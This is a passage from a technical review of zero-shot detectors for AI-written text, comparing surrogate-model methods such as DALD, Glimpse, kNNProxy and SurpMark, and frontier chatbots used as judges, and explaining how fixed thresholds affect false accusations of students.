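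These results support the idea of shared habits. All the machine text in training came from GPT-3.5, but the 17 test models exclude it and include models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. There is no particular reason to expect a surrogate trained to match GPT-3.5 to work on all of them. But Fu and colleagues overstate their case when they describe preference optimisation as just another way of mimicking the generator. Its objective already rewards the difference between human and machine text, and their own method mainly removes the limit on how far training can change the surrogate.

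### Learning a better use of the same probabilities

*AdaDetectGPT* leaves the surrogate alone and changes how the detector uses its log-probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT adds them up as they are. AdaDetectGPT first passes each one through a learned function $w$:

$$T_w(x) = \frac{\sum_l \big[w(\log s(x_l)) - \mathbb{E}\,w(\log s(\tilde{x}_l))\big]}{\sqrt{\sum_l \operatorname{Var}\,w(\log s(\tilde{x}_l))}}$$

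Here $\tilde{x}_l$ is a token drawn from the surrogate given the same preceding words. The method chooses $w$ to classify as many human texts correctly as possible while holding the share of missed machine texts fixed. Finding $w$ only requires solving a system of linear equations, which takes far less compute than tuning a language model.

In the two-word language, with "yes" at 60% for the machine and 90% for people, a function $w$ that gives the rarer word the higher score turns the gap of −0.12 into a positive one. But $w$ depends only on a token's probability, so if the machine uses both words equally often, they get the same score and no choice of $w$ can separate machine text from human text. The paper reports gains of up to 20% in AUROC over the best alternative when the surrogate differs from the target, and up to 37% when the detector has the target's own probabilities. The gain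 in the second setting shows that a perfect match with the target does not by itself give the best score.

Other recent methods model human writing in different ways. *HLPD* tunes the scoring model towards human writing instead of machine writing. In *Leveraging Human and Machine Preferences for Zero-shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues give more weight to tokens on which human and machine predictions differ most. *SPADE* (2026) learns two soft prompts, one for AI writing and one for human writing. Each is a sequence of trainable vectors placed before the text. The score is the text's log-probability after the AI prompt minus its log-probability after the human prompt, which is an estimated log-likelihood ratio.

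### Comparing a chatbot with its own base model

A base model can also stand in for $h$, since it learned mostly from human writing. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Imprint*, compute a text's log-probability under Llama-2-7B and under its chat version, then take the difference:

$$\Delta(x) = \log p_{\text{chat}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

They represent instruction tuning as multiplying the base model's probability of each text by $e^{V(x)}$, where $V$ measures how well the text fits the example answers. Preference tuning then maximises a reward $R(x)$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the instruction-tuned model. The solution multiplies the probability by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$, so

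$$\Delta(x) = V(x) + \frac{R(x)}{\beta} - C$$

where $C$ is a constant. The difference keeps what tuning added and cancels whatever makes a subject easy or hard for both models. This derivation concerns only Llama's own tuning. It doesn't prove that text from GPT-4 or Claude will score highly too, which depends on their makers having rewarded similar things. The method therefore relies on shared habits, and its results test whether they exist.

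The targets in the main component test were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama-2 came out before all three, so its training data can't include their text.

| Score | News | Stories | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, base model | 0.696 | 0.892 | 0.821 |
| Log-likelihood, chat model | 0.700 | 0.873 | 0.792 |
| Difference $\Delta$ | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.977 |
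| Weighted and standardised difference | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

The chat model's log-likelihood alone was no better than the base model's. Simply replacing a base model with a chatbot therefore didn't help this score, but comparing the two models helped a great deal. (DALD uses the curvature score, which could respond differently.)

The last row multiplies each token's difference by its negative log-probability under the chat model, then standardises the total much as Fast-DetectGPT does. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 under the chat model and 0.05 under the base model. Its difference is −1.61 and its weight is 4.61, so it contributes −7.4. A token with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 contributes only +0.1. The score therefore depends heavily on surprising words that tuning made even less likely, and such words are more common in human text.

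Wu, Huang and colleagues also prove that, for long texts, a standardised version of $\Delta$ is at least as good as Fast-DetectGPT. They assume, among other things, that the base model's average log-probability per token is the same for human and machine choices. Their own results cast doubt on this, since the base model's log-likelihood separates human from machine stories with an AUROC of 0.892.

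The unweighted difference is less reliable on broader benchmarks. It scored 0.931 to Fast-DetectGPT's 0.821 on the multi-model part of DetectRL, but 0.705 to 0.811 on M4. The weighted version beat Fast-DetectGPT on all five benchmark sets. Its lowest score was 0.852 on RAID, which includes text from several models without chat training. A method based on chatbots' shared habits should do worse on such text, though RAID's altered texts may also have lowered the score.

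This method avoids tuning a surrogate, but the choice of models still matters. With the weighted score, the average AUROC was 0.995 for the Llama-2 pair, 0.967 for a Llama-3.1 pair, 0.930 for a GPT-J pair and 0.890 for a Falcon pair.

### The cost of using human examples

DALD needs only machine text, but *Imitate Before Detect*, *DetectAnyLLM*, *AdaDetectGPT* and *SPADE* also need human examples, which makes them more like trained classifiers. A surrogate trained on one collection of human writing may learn features peculiar to that collection. In *Imitate Before Detect*, 57% of the training texts came from academic papers. A school would want to distinguish machine text from its students' writing, which may be quite different from academic papers.

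Fu and colleagues' experiments with $\gamma$ show that a closer fit to the training examples can reduce accuracy on other text. Raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 50 slightly lowered the AUROC on the training pairs, from 0.996 to 0.988, but raised it on polished text from MIRAGE, from 0.869 to 0.935. *AdaDetectGPT* should be less prone to such overfitting because it learns only a single curve, but this also limits its flexibility.

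Because these methods train on human examples, they could also fail after the kind of model update that made Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers fail. The surrogates in *DetectAnyLLM* were trained on GPT-3.5 text and transferred well to models from 2024 and early 2025, but MIRAGE doesn't include GPT-5.

Using a base model in place of human examples avoids collecting them, but the detector still relies on the assumption that people write like the text in the base model's training data. Schoolchildren and people writing in a second language may write differently.

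## Can the gap be closed without fine-tuning?

Unlike fine-tuning and contrastive training, some methods leave the surrogate's weights unchanged. They recover more of the closed model's probabilities from its API, correct the surrogate's probabilities at each position, or use a score that works despite a poor match between the two models. Another option is to ask a strong chatbot who wrote the text, without using the probabilities.

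### Estimating the missing probabilities

Some APIs could return the log-probability of each token in a submitted text, along with the probabilities of the few most likely alternatives. That is enough to compute $\log p(x)$ in the Fast-DetectGPT score, but $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. *Glimpse* estimates the missing probabilities. It doesn't have to match them to specific tokens, because $\mu$ at each position is the sum of $p(k)\log p(k)$ over the ranks $k$.

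Suppose the API returns the top $K$ probabilities, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains. The method has three ways to spread $p_{\text{rest}}$ over the lower ranks. The geometric estimator makes each probability a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the one before:

$$p(k) = p_K\,\rho^{\,k-K}, \qquad \rho \approx \frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{p_K + p_{\text{rest}}}$$

The Zipfian estimator has a longer tail, modelled on the way word frequencies fall with rank in ordinary language:

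$$p(k) = p_K\left(\frac{\beta}{k-K+\beta}\right)^{\alpha}$$

It searches a table of 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for values that account for $p_{\text{rest}}$ and stay near 1 and 2.7, which are typical of English. The third estimator is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the full distributions of GPT-Neo-2.7B. It takes the logarithms of the top probabilities and predicts how to divide the remainder.

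In the paper's illustration, the text begins with "President", and the most likely next words are "Joe" (0.37), "Biden" (0.24) and "Donald" (0.11). That leaves 0.28, so $\rho$ is 0.72 and the next two ranks get 0.079 and 0.057. With this tail, $\mu$ is −1.90, and "Joe", with a log-probability of −0.99, is 0.91 above it. If the detector set the missing probabilities to zero, $\mu$ would be −0.95. "Joe" would then fall slightly below $\mu$, and the model's most likely word would count as weak evidence of a human author. In tests with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, using zeros in place of the geometric tail lowered the AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931.

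Estimating the tail more accurately doesn't necessarily improve detection. When *Glimpse* compared its estimates with GPT-Neo's real distributions, the neural estimator was the most accurate and the geometric one the least, but the geometric estimator detected machine text at least as well as the neural one.

The main experiment used Fast-DetectGPT on text from five commercial models, with news, stories and biomedical answers pooled. The results below use the geometric estimator, except in the first row, where the open surrogates need no estimate.

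| Scoring model | ChatGPT text | GPT-4 text | Gemini 1.5 Pro text | Average, five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, with GPT-J for sampling | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.807 | 0.906 |
| Babbage | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.808 | 0.919 |
| Davinci | 0.976 | 0.913 | 0.860 | 0.937 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.895 | 0.955 |

Babbage and Davinci are OpenAI base models, which the paper lists at 1.3 and 175 billion parameters. GPT-4 worked best as the scoring model for its own text. But GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, did no better than Babbage on ChatGPT's text, and it beat GPT-4 on Gemini's text. Access to the target's probabilities therefore explains only part of the improvement. For Claude and Gemini, the method doesn't provide those probabilities and only replaces an open surrogate with a closed one.

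The closed models were better surrogates than several newer open ones. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.787, Qwen2.5-7B 0.746 and Phi-2 0.679. The advantage also held on ChatGPT text in six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Urdu, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.977 and the standard surrogates 0.886.

### The loss of API probabilities

All of this depends on an API that scores text the user supplies. OpenAI offered that through its Completions API, an older interface where a model continues a text instead of replying to a message. In 2023, OpenAI labelled this interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to publicly release new models on it. The experiments with GPT-4 used a version on Microsoft's Azure platform, but GPT-4's API no longer returns the top probabilities.

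For targets newer than those in the original tests, *kNNProxy* could therefore run the method only with Davinci. On the eight commercial models in Mix8, the method averaged 0.930, compared with 0.893 for standard Fast-DetectGPT and 0.923 for DALD. It scored 0.987 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its 0.845 on GPT-4 Turbo was slightly below the standard detector's 0.854.

Even that option may no longer be available. A list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for Davinci, Babbage and the last GPT-3.5 model on the old interface. If OpenAI kept to that date, none of its four models in the table above is still available in the form the method needs. Other providers are unlikely to offer a replacement. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* says that APIs that return no log-probabilities are more common than those that do.

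The mathematics is still valid, and a provider could make the method usable again by restoring one feature. But a detector that depends on that feature can suddenly stop working, even if the target model hasn't changed.

### Retrieving the target's word choices

A stored collection of the target's text doesn't carry this risk. *kNNProxy* adapts the $k$-nearest-neighbour language model, which helps a model predict text by looking up similar passages. It first runs the target's text through the surrogate and, at each position, stores the surrogate's vector for the preceding words together with the next token. For Mix8, the stored text was GPT-4's responses in WildChat, the source of DALD's training text.

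When the detector reads a suspect essay, it computes the same kind of vector at each position and finds the $k$ closest vectors in the store. A neighbour $j$ at distance $d_j$ gets the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{-d_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Adding up the weights of the neighbours followed by token $v$ gives a retrieved probability $r(v)$. The method then mixes this with the surrogate's own probability:

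$$\hat{s}(v) = \lambda\, s(v) + (1-\lambda)\, r(v)$$

Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars uses $\hat{s}$ in place of $s$.

Take the three-token example with the surrogate (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and suppose the search returns four neighbours. Two are at distance 1 and continue with A, and two are at distance 2 and continue with B and C. With $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives:

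| Token | Surrogate $s$ | Retrieved $r$ | Mixture $\hat{s}$ | Target $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The divergence from the target falls from 0.18 to 0.04 nats. The gap between machine and human scores rises from 0.14 to 0.32 nats, or from 0.50 to 0.66 when divided by $\sigma$. A perfect match would give 0.73.

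In the formula, a word that none of the neighbours supplies has a retrieved probability of zero, so its log-probability changes by $\log\lambda$, which is −0.69 if $\lambda$ is 0.5. This may explain why the correction lowered the scores of both answers in the example about health care in Kenya. The human answer fell by 0.69 nats per token, as it would if $\lambda$ were 0.5 throughout and the store never contained the human's next word in a similar context. GPT-4's answer fell by only 0.29, so the neighbours must have supplied some of its words. If this explanation is right, the method works largely by penalising words that the target doesn't use in similar places.

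### A loose error bound

*kNNProxy* proves a limit on the difference between the retrieved distribution $r$ and the target's distribution $q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_v |q(v) - r(v)| \le L\,r_{\text{eff}} + V\sqrt{\frac{\log(2V/\delta)}{2k_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The first term covers the error from using contexts that are similar but not identical. $r_{\text{eff}}$ is the weighted average distance to the neighbours, and $L$ limits how fast the target's distribution can change with distance. The second term covers sampling error, since each neighbour provides only one draw. $k_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_j a_j^2$ is the effective number of neighbours, which equals $k$ if all the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. $V$ is the vocabulary size.

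The factor $V$ makes the second term too large for the bound to be useful. Falcon-7B's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens. With 1,024 equally weighted neighbours, the most the paper tried, and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is about 5,500. The sum on the left can never exceed 2, even for two distributions with no tokens in common. Bringing the term below 2 would take nearly 8 billion neighbours, but the largest store had 6 million entries.

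The factor comes from a loose step in the proof, which divides the permitted error equally among all the tokens, including the tens of thousands the target would never use at that position. A standard variance argument gives a much smaller bound. If the neighbours' contexts allow only $m$ different tokens between them, the average chance error is at most $\sqrt{m/k_{\text{eff}}}$. With 20 plausible tokens and 1,024 neighbours, this bound is 0.14.

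A tighter formula would still rest on the proof's assumptions. The proof treats the neighbours' tokens as independent draws, although several may come from the same response. It also assumes that the target behaves similarly in all nearby contexts, including those in human-written text. And a limit on the error of $r$ doesn't guarantee that the detector will rank texts correctly.

The bound is still useful in practice, because it suggests that retrieval is reliable where the neighbours are close and their weights are spread out. The method uses this to choose $k$ and $\tau$ at each position, and gives the retrieved distribution more weight where it looks more reliable than is usual for that text. This raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.906 with the best fixed $k$ to 0.911.

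### How much retrieval contributes

On Mix8, the full method raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.954, and Binoculars' from 0.974 to 0.990. The Binoculars comparison is cleaner because it uses the same pair of Falcon models with and without the correction. The correction removed about three-fifths of Binoculars' ranking errors and helped on all eight targets, most of all on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.975. The store contained only text from GPT-4, which again suggests that commercial chatbots share many patterns in their writing.

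Only part of the improvement comes from retrieval. In a test of the individual settings, the AUROC rose from 0.810 with the surrogate alone to 0.911 with adaptive retrieval. Limiting extremely low log-probabilities, as described earlier, added another 0.03. This step uses nothing from the target and would probably help an ordinary surrogate too, so roughly a quarter of the total gain is unrelated to alignment.

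The results also don't show that retrieval is better than fine-tuning, because much of *kNNProxy*'s advantage over DALD could come from its choice of surrogate. *kNNProxy* averaged 0.954 with a Falcon surrogate, while DALD averaged 0.923 with a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. When *kNNProxy* applied its correction to Llama-2-7B, it averaged 0.924 on five of the eight targets, and DALD averaged 0.939 on the same five. These last two figures come from different experiments, so other settings may differ.

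On DetectRL, the correction raised Fast-DetectGPT from 0.596 to 0.989 and Binoculars from 0.833 to 0.998. The store came from the benchmark's own training texts, which have the same subjects, models and kinds of edit as the test texts. Like the RoBERTa classifier that did so well here, the store may have captured the edits as well as the models. With a single threshold and stored text from a different model, the corrected Binoculars had an average F1 score of 0.91.

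To handle unfamiliar subjects, an extension keeps a separate store for each subject and sends each essay to the store with the most similar sentences. It picked the right subject more than 97% of the time. But when the essay's own subject had no store, routing gave an average F1 score of 0.911, only slightly above the 0.909 from using any one of the other stores.

For a new model version, the user has to collect text and run it through the surrogate once, without any training. But the stored entries take up much more space than DALD's adapters, which need about 80 megabytes. Each entry for Falcon-7B is a vector of 4,544 numbers, so 6 million entries would take about 55 gigabytes at two bytes per number, though compression can reduce this. Storing fewer entries saves space but, as noted earlier, makes detection less accurate.

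### Comparing patterns of surprise

Another approach is to look for a pattern that remains despite the surrogate's errors. SurpMark, the detector in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, starts with each token's surprisal, or negative log-probability. It sorts the tokens into six or seven levels, from predictable to highly surprising, and counts how often one level follows another. These counts give a table of transition probabilities.

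The useful pattern is what happens after a surprise. Language models tend to return at once to highly predictable tokens, and people do so less. For example, suppose a predictable token follows a surprising one 80% of the time in machine text and 60% of the time in human text. An essay has 20 surprising tokens, and predictable ones follow 16 of them. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$16\log\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 4\log\frac{0.2}{0.4} = 1.83$$

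in favour of a machine. With 12 instead of 16, it would be 2.09 in favour of a person.

SurpMark estimates both sets of transition probabilities from reference texts, normally 300 human and 300 machine ones. To compare a reference table $A$ with the essay's table $B$, it uses a weighted form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$GJS(A,B) = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D(A\,\|\,M) + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}D(B\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \frac{\alpha A + B}{1+\alpha}$$

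Here $\alpha$ is the length of the reference divided by the length of the essay. The score is the essay's divergence from the machine reference minus its divergence from the human one, so a low score suggests a machine. The paper proves that this difference is a log-likelihood ratio if each level of surprise depends only on the one before. This assumption loses little information in practice, since knowing the level two tokens back added less than 0.01 bits per token.

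The surrogate scores the references and the essay alike, so it doesn't matter if its probabilities are generally too high or too low. All that matters is that the two kinds of writing still produce different transitions. These are the AUROCs for three closed models, averaged over news, stories and encyclopedia text:

| Target | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | R-Detect | SurpMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
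| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.725 | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.683 | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.434 | 0.497 | 0.678 | 0.813 |

SurpMark still works on GPT-5-chat, where Fast-DetectGPT tends to rank human text as more machine-like than the model's. According to the paper, a strong model's overall mix of surprising and predictable tokens is almost the same as a person's, but the order of those tokens still differs. However, SurpMark's average of 0.78 means it misranks more than a fifth of pairs.

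The comparison also favours SurpMark in two ways. The default surrogate was the small GPT-2 Large, and most of the other detectors did better on GPT-5-chat with a stronger one. More importantly, SurpMark had machine references generated by the target from the same kind of prompt as the test texts, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had no such examples. R-Detect is the fairest baseline because it also compares a text with human and machine references, and SurpMark beat it by 0.09 on average.

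References on another subject worked nearly as well. In the DetectRL tests, the AUROC for detecting AI-written reviews was 0.902 with references made from reviews, 0.883 with stories and 0.855 with scientific abstracts. About 100 references were enough, and accuracy rose quickly until essays reached 150 to 200 tokens. The paper reports an AUROC of at least 0.99 on paraphrased text, higher than on the ordinary test texts, but it describes the paraphrased texts as versions of the reference texts. A detector would not have the original of an unknown essay among its references.

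The main tests don't show how SurpMark performs with references from an earlier version of the target. If the target's tendency to return to predictable words persists across updates, old references may keep working. If not, the user needs a few hundred new texts, far fewer than DALD or a large retrieval store requires.

### Doing without a surrogate

*HLD* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses no surrogate. Its detector models human and machine writing with $n$-grams, which are short sequences of neighbouring items, and compares how well each model fits the text. Suppose "crucial" follows "plays a" in 30 of 100 cases in a machine collection and in 5 of 100 in a human one. Finding "crucial" after "plays a" then adds $\log 6 = 1.79$ to the evidence that a machine wrote the text. The detector makes similar comparisons for sentence structure and meaning, which should change less than the wording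 when someone paraphrases a text.

According to Papernotes' *HLD*, a secondary summary of the paper, the structural level uses parts of speech and grammatical relations, the semantic level searches for passages with similar meaning, and a small trained classifier combines the results. The summary reports that the method averaged an AUROC of 0.991 on DetectRL's four models, compared with 0.982 for a RoBERTa classifier. When both were trained on GPT-3.5's text and tested on other models' text, the method scored 0.925 and RoBERTa scored 0.919.

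HLD avoids surrogate mismatch, but it has the same weakness as other detectors that learn from examples. Its results are close to RoBERTa's, and removing the word level did the most damage on an unfamiliar subject. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifier, which also relied on vocabulary through word frequencies, failed on GPT-5. HLD's use of sentence structure and meaning might make it more durable, but that would need to be tested on a similarly large model update.

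### Asking a frontier model

Even through an API that returns only text, one can ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote an essay. Earlier studies found this unreliable, but *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy has risen quickly with newer models. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate at judging whether a human or an AI wrote the text. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, reached 94%.

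Each judge saw one document, without web access or reference texts. The prompt asked it to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and estimate what share of the prose and of the ideas came from AI. An estimate of at least 0.5 for the prose counted as a verdict of AI writing. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on the prose in the sample:

| Judge | Human ideas and prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas and prose | Human ideas, AI prose |
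|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 98.7 | 76.0 | 95.1 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 85.6 | 56.0 | 89.5 | 53.4 |
| Pangram 4.1 (trained detector) | 100.0 | 96.0 | 96.5 | not scored |

On the full collection of about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by humans, while Pangram flagged none. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, though the results hardly favour the company.

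The judges are weakest when a model has written or edited a person's ideas. Some of these errors depend on the definition of AI prose, which here includes human text with very light edits, in the lightest set a median of 2% of the words. But the judges also make mistakes in reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes treated a date in the text as proof that the text predated language models. When it did this on AI prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

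Open models are much less reliable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the fully human texts and 44% of the texts in which people had put a model's ideas into their own words. A school that can't send its students' essays to an outside company therefore has much less reliable models to choose from.

Most of the test collections were public, so the judges could have seen them in training. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested the judges on 200 stories published or generated after their training data ended, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. They also tested the judges on 1,000 recent news articles. The judges flagged as AI-written between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written, but no one knows for certain who wrote them.

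The judges don't need to recognise the exact model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but never the exact version for any of the 24 models released in 2026. This suggests the judges may keep working after updates that preserve a company's style, though a larger change could still defeat them. An earlier version of Pangram missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, so judges that match Pangram on existing collections could still miss text from a new model.

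The judge can also change, because a provider may update the model behind an API and so alter its verdicts on the same essay. Chauvin describes a cheap method for detecting such changes that sends very short prompts, requests a single output token each time, and works even if the API returns no log-probabilities. Finding out whether the judge has become better or worse still takes a new test on labelled texts.

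### What each method requires

The table includes DALD for comparison. "Human examples" means human texts used for the score itself. Every method that sets its own threshold also needs human texts to set it, and all of them need testing after an update.

| Method | Target text | API access when scoring | Training | Human examples | Work at each model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALD | About 2,000 responses | None | Fine-tuning of adapters | None | Collect text and fine-tune again |
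| *Glimpse* | None | Probabilities of the submitted tokens and the top alternatives | None, or one small network | None | Switch scoring model if a better one is available |
| *kNNProxy* | Up to 6 million tokens | None | None | None | Collect text and rebuild the store |
| SurpMark | 100 to 300 texts | None | Clustering and counting only | 100 to 300 texts | Replace the machine references if accuracy falls |
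| HLD | A small collection | None | Counting and a small classifier | A small collection | Collect text, recount and retrain |
| Frontier model as judge | None | Text replies only | None | None | Change the judge or prompt if accuracy falls |

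## Does an improved score still hold at a fixed threshold?

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which measure how well a detector ranks machine texts above human ones. A teacher with a single essay has nothing to rank it against, so the teacher needs a threshold, fixed in advance, above which a score counts as evidence of machine writing. Adding 2 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged. But if human scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold that used to flag 1% of human texts would then flag about 37%.

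### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, and a chatbot wrote 100 of them. The table shows what happens at different false positive and detection rates.

| False positive rate | Machine essays caught | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 9 of 104 (9%) |
| 1% | 30 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| 5% | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 45 of 140 (32%) |

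The detection rate can fall from 95% to 30% when students switch to a newer chatbot. The detector then catches fewer chatbot essays but still wrongly flags nine students, so each flag is weaker evidence. If detection fell to zero, as it nearly did for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on several of Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 model versions, all nine flags would be wrong. The false positive rate can also rise to 5% if the threshold no longer suits the human essays, even when the detector ranks texts as well as before. The school couldn't detect either problem from the number of flags, because it doesn't know how many essays a chatbot wrote.

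### A new threshold for each surrogate

Fine-tuning a surrogate changes the scores of both human and machine text. In the earlier three-token example, suppose tuning changes the surrogate from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which matches the target exactly. The table shows Fast-DetectGPT scores for texts with 25 independent positions, using a normal approximation and the same model for sampling and scoring.

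| Surrogate | Mean human score | Mean machine score | Threshold for 1% false positives | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −1.25 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 41% |
| After tuning | −3.66 | 0 | −0.92 | 82% |

Tuning doubles the detection rate if the user sets a new threshold. At the old threshold of 1.42, the tuned surrogate would catch only 8% of machine texts, even though its AUROC has risen from 0.97 to 0.99. The reverse mistake, using the untuned surrogate with the new threshold of −0.92, is worse for students because it would flag 39% of human texts.

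A threshold applies only to the score it was chosen for. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that on RAID, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 23.2% of human texts with Fast-DetectGPT and none with Binoculars. Hans and colleagues chose the Binoculars threshold of 0.901 for their pair of Falcon models, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a pair that includes a DALD surrogate.

Setting a new threshold requires only human texts. In the procedure from *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a user with 1,000 human texts and a target false positive rate of 1% sorts the texts' scores from lowest to highest and flags any later text that scores above the 990th. The human texts should resemble the texts being judged and must not be in the surrogate's training data.

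Setting a new threshold can restore a detector's false positive rate without restoring its detection rate. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, ran Binoculars on RAID with its usual Falcon pair and with a pair of Gemma-4-12B models. They set a separate threshold for each pair, aiming to flag 0.1% of human texts. Both came close to that target on 7,521 other human texts, where the Falcon pair flagged seven and the Gemma pair flagged six. But the Falcon pair caught 41.3% of machine texts, many of them deliberately altered, while the newer Gemma pair caught 0.7%.

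### The same threshold on other kinds of text

Even with the same surrogate, a threshold that works on one collection can fail on another. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, set thresholds on 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from the GEN benchmark, allowing at most 5% false positives. They applied these thresholds to unedited English texts from three benchmarks. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both used the Falcon pair throughout.

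| Test texts | Fast-DetectGPT, false positives | Fast-DetectGPT, caught | Binoculars, false positives | Binoculars, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 3.9% | 25% | 3.8% | 23% |
| HART | 3.7% | 83% | 6.6% | 86% |
| DetectRL-X | 24.9% | 49% | 30.2% | 57% |

On DetectRL-X, the detectors flagged between a quarter and a third of human texts as machine-written. Their detection rates are also misleading, because with thresholds that held false positives there to 5%, Fast-DetectGPT would catch only 16% of machine texts and Binoculars 9%.

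The size of this shift depends on the score. Tang and colleagues' detector measures how much each token's probability rises when the surrogate is given all the preceding text instead of only the previous token. On DetectRL-X, it wrongly flagged 7.0% of human texts and caught 70% of machine texts.

Text length can also cause the shift. A score that averages over tokens varies more for short texts, so more human texts end up above a fixed threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the false positive rate at length $n$ for a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts at length $n_0$:

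$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(2.33\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. Halving the length raises the rate from 1% to 5%, as in the school example, and quartering it raises the rate to 12%.

In tests on real text, a Binoculars threshold set to flag 5% of 200-token human passages flagged 29% of 10-token ones. For mean log-likelihood, the rate at 10 tokens was only 1%. Short passages give the surrogate less context, so it predicts human text less well on average, and mean log-likelihood scores move away from the threshold. As a result, the detector also misses more AI-written text.

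Pooling different kinds of human text can hide errors as well. Janga and Zhan set a log-likelihood threshold on a mixture of Wikipedia passages, news and product reviews, each cut to 50 tokens. The overall false positive rate was 4.9%, close to the target of 5%, but the rate was 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. A school should therefore set its threshold using essays by similar students, of similar length and on similar subjects.

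### DALD at low false positive rates

Zeng and colleagues plot the share of machine texts caught against the false positive rate for DALD, Fast-DetectGPT and DNA-GPT. At low false positive rates, DALD catches the largest share of machine-written news, stories and biomedical answers, so its gains in AUROC don't come only from thresholds too loose for practical use.

But each curve is based on only 150 human texts. Even if a threshold flagged none of them, the true false positive rate could be as high as 2% at 95% confidence.

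Each point on such a curve also uses the threshold that gives that rate on the test texts themselves, so the curves don't show whether a threshold set on news would work on biomedical answers. The existing scores would be enough to check this, because DALD used the same tuned surrogate for all three subjects. One could set a threshold on the human-written news articles and stories, then count how many human-written biomedical answers it flags.

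### One threshold across several models

*kNNProxy* comes closer to this test. It reports F1 scores on DetectRL with a single threshold for its corrected detectors across all models and subjects. F1 is calculated from precision (the share of correct flags) and recall (the share of machine texts caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

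A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. In the school example, the three rows of the table have F1 scores of 0.93, 0.43 and 0.79. The detector that wrongly flags 45 students scores well above the one that wrongly flags nine, because F1 gives equal weight to a missed machine essay and a false accusation. F1 also depends on the mix of human and machine texts. In a test with equal numbers of each, flagging everything gives an F1 score of 0.67.

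For the test across models, the stored text came from one of DetectRL's four models and the test texts from the other three. The test across subjects worked the same way.

| Detector | Average F1, other models | Average F1, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.332 | 0.484 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with *kNNProxy* | 0.783 | 0.795 |
| Binoculars | 0.737 | 0.774 |
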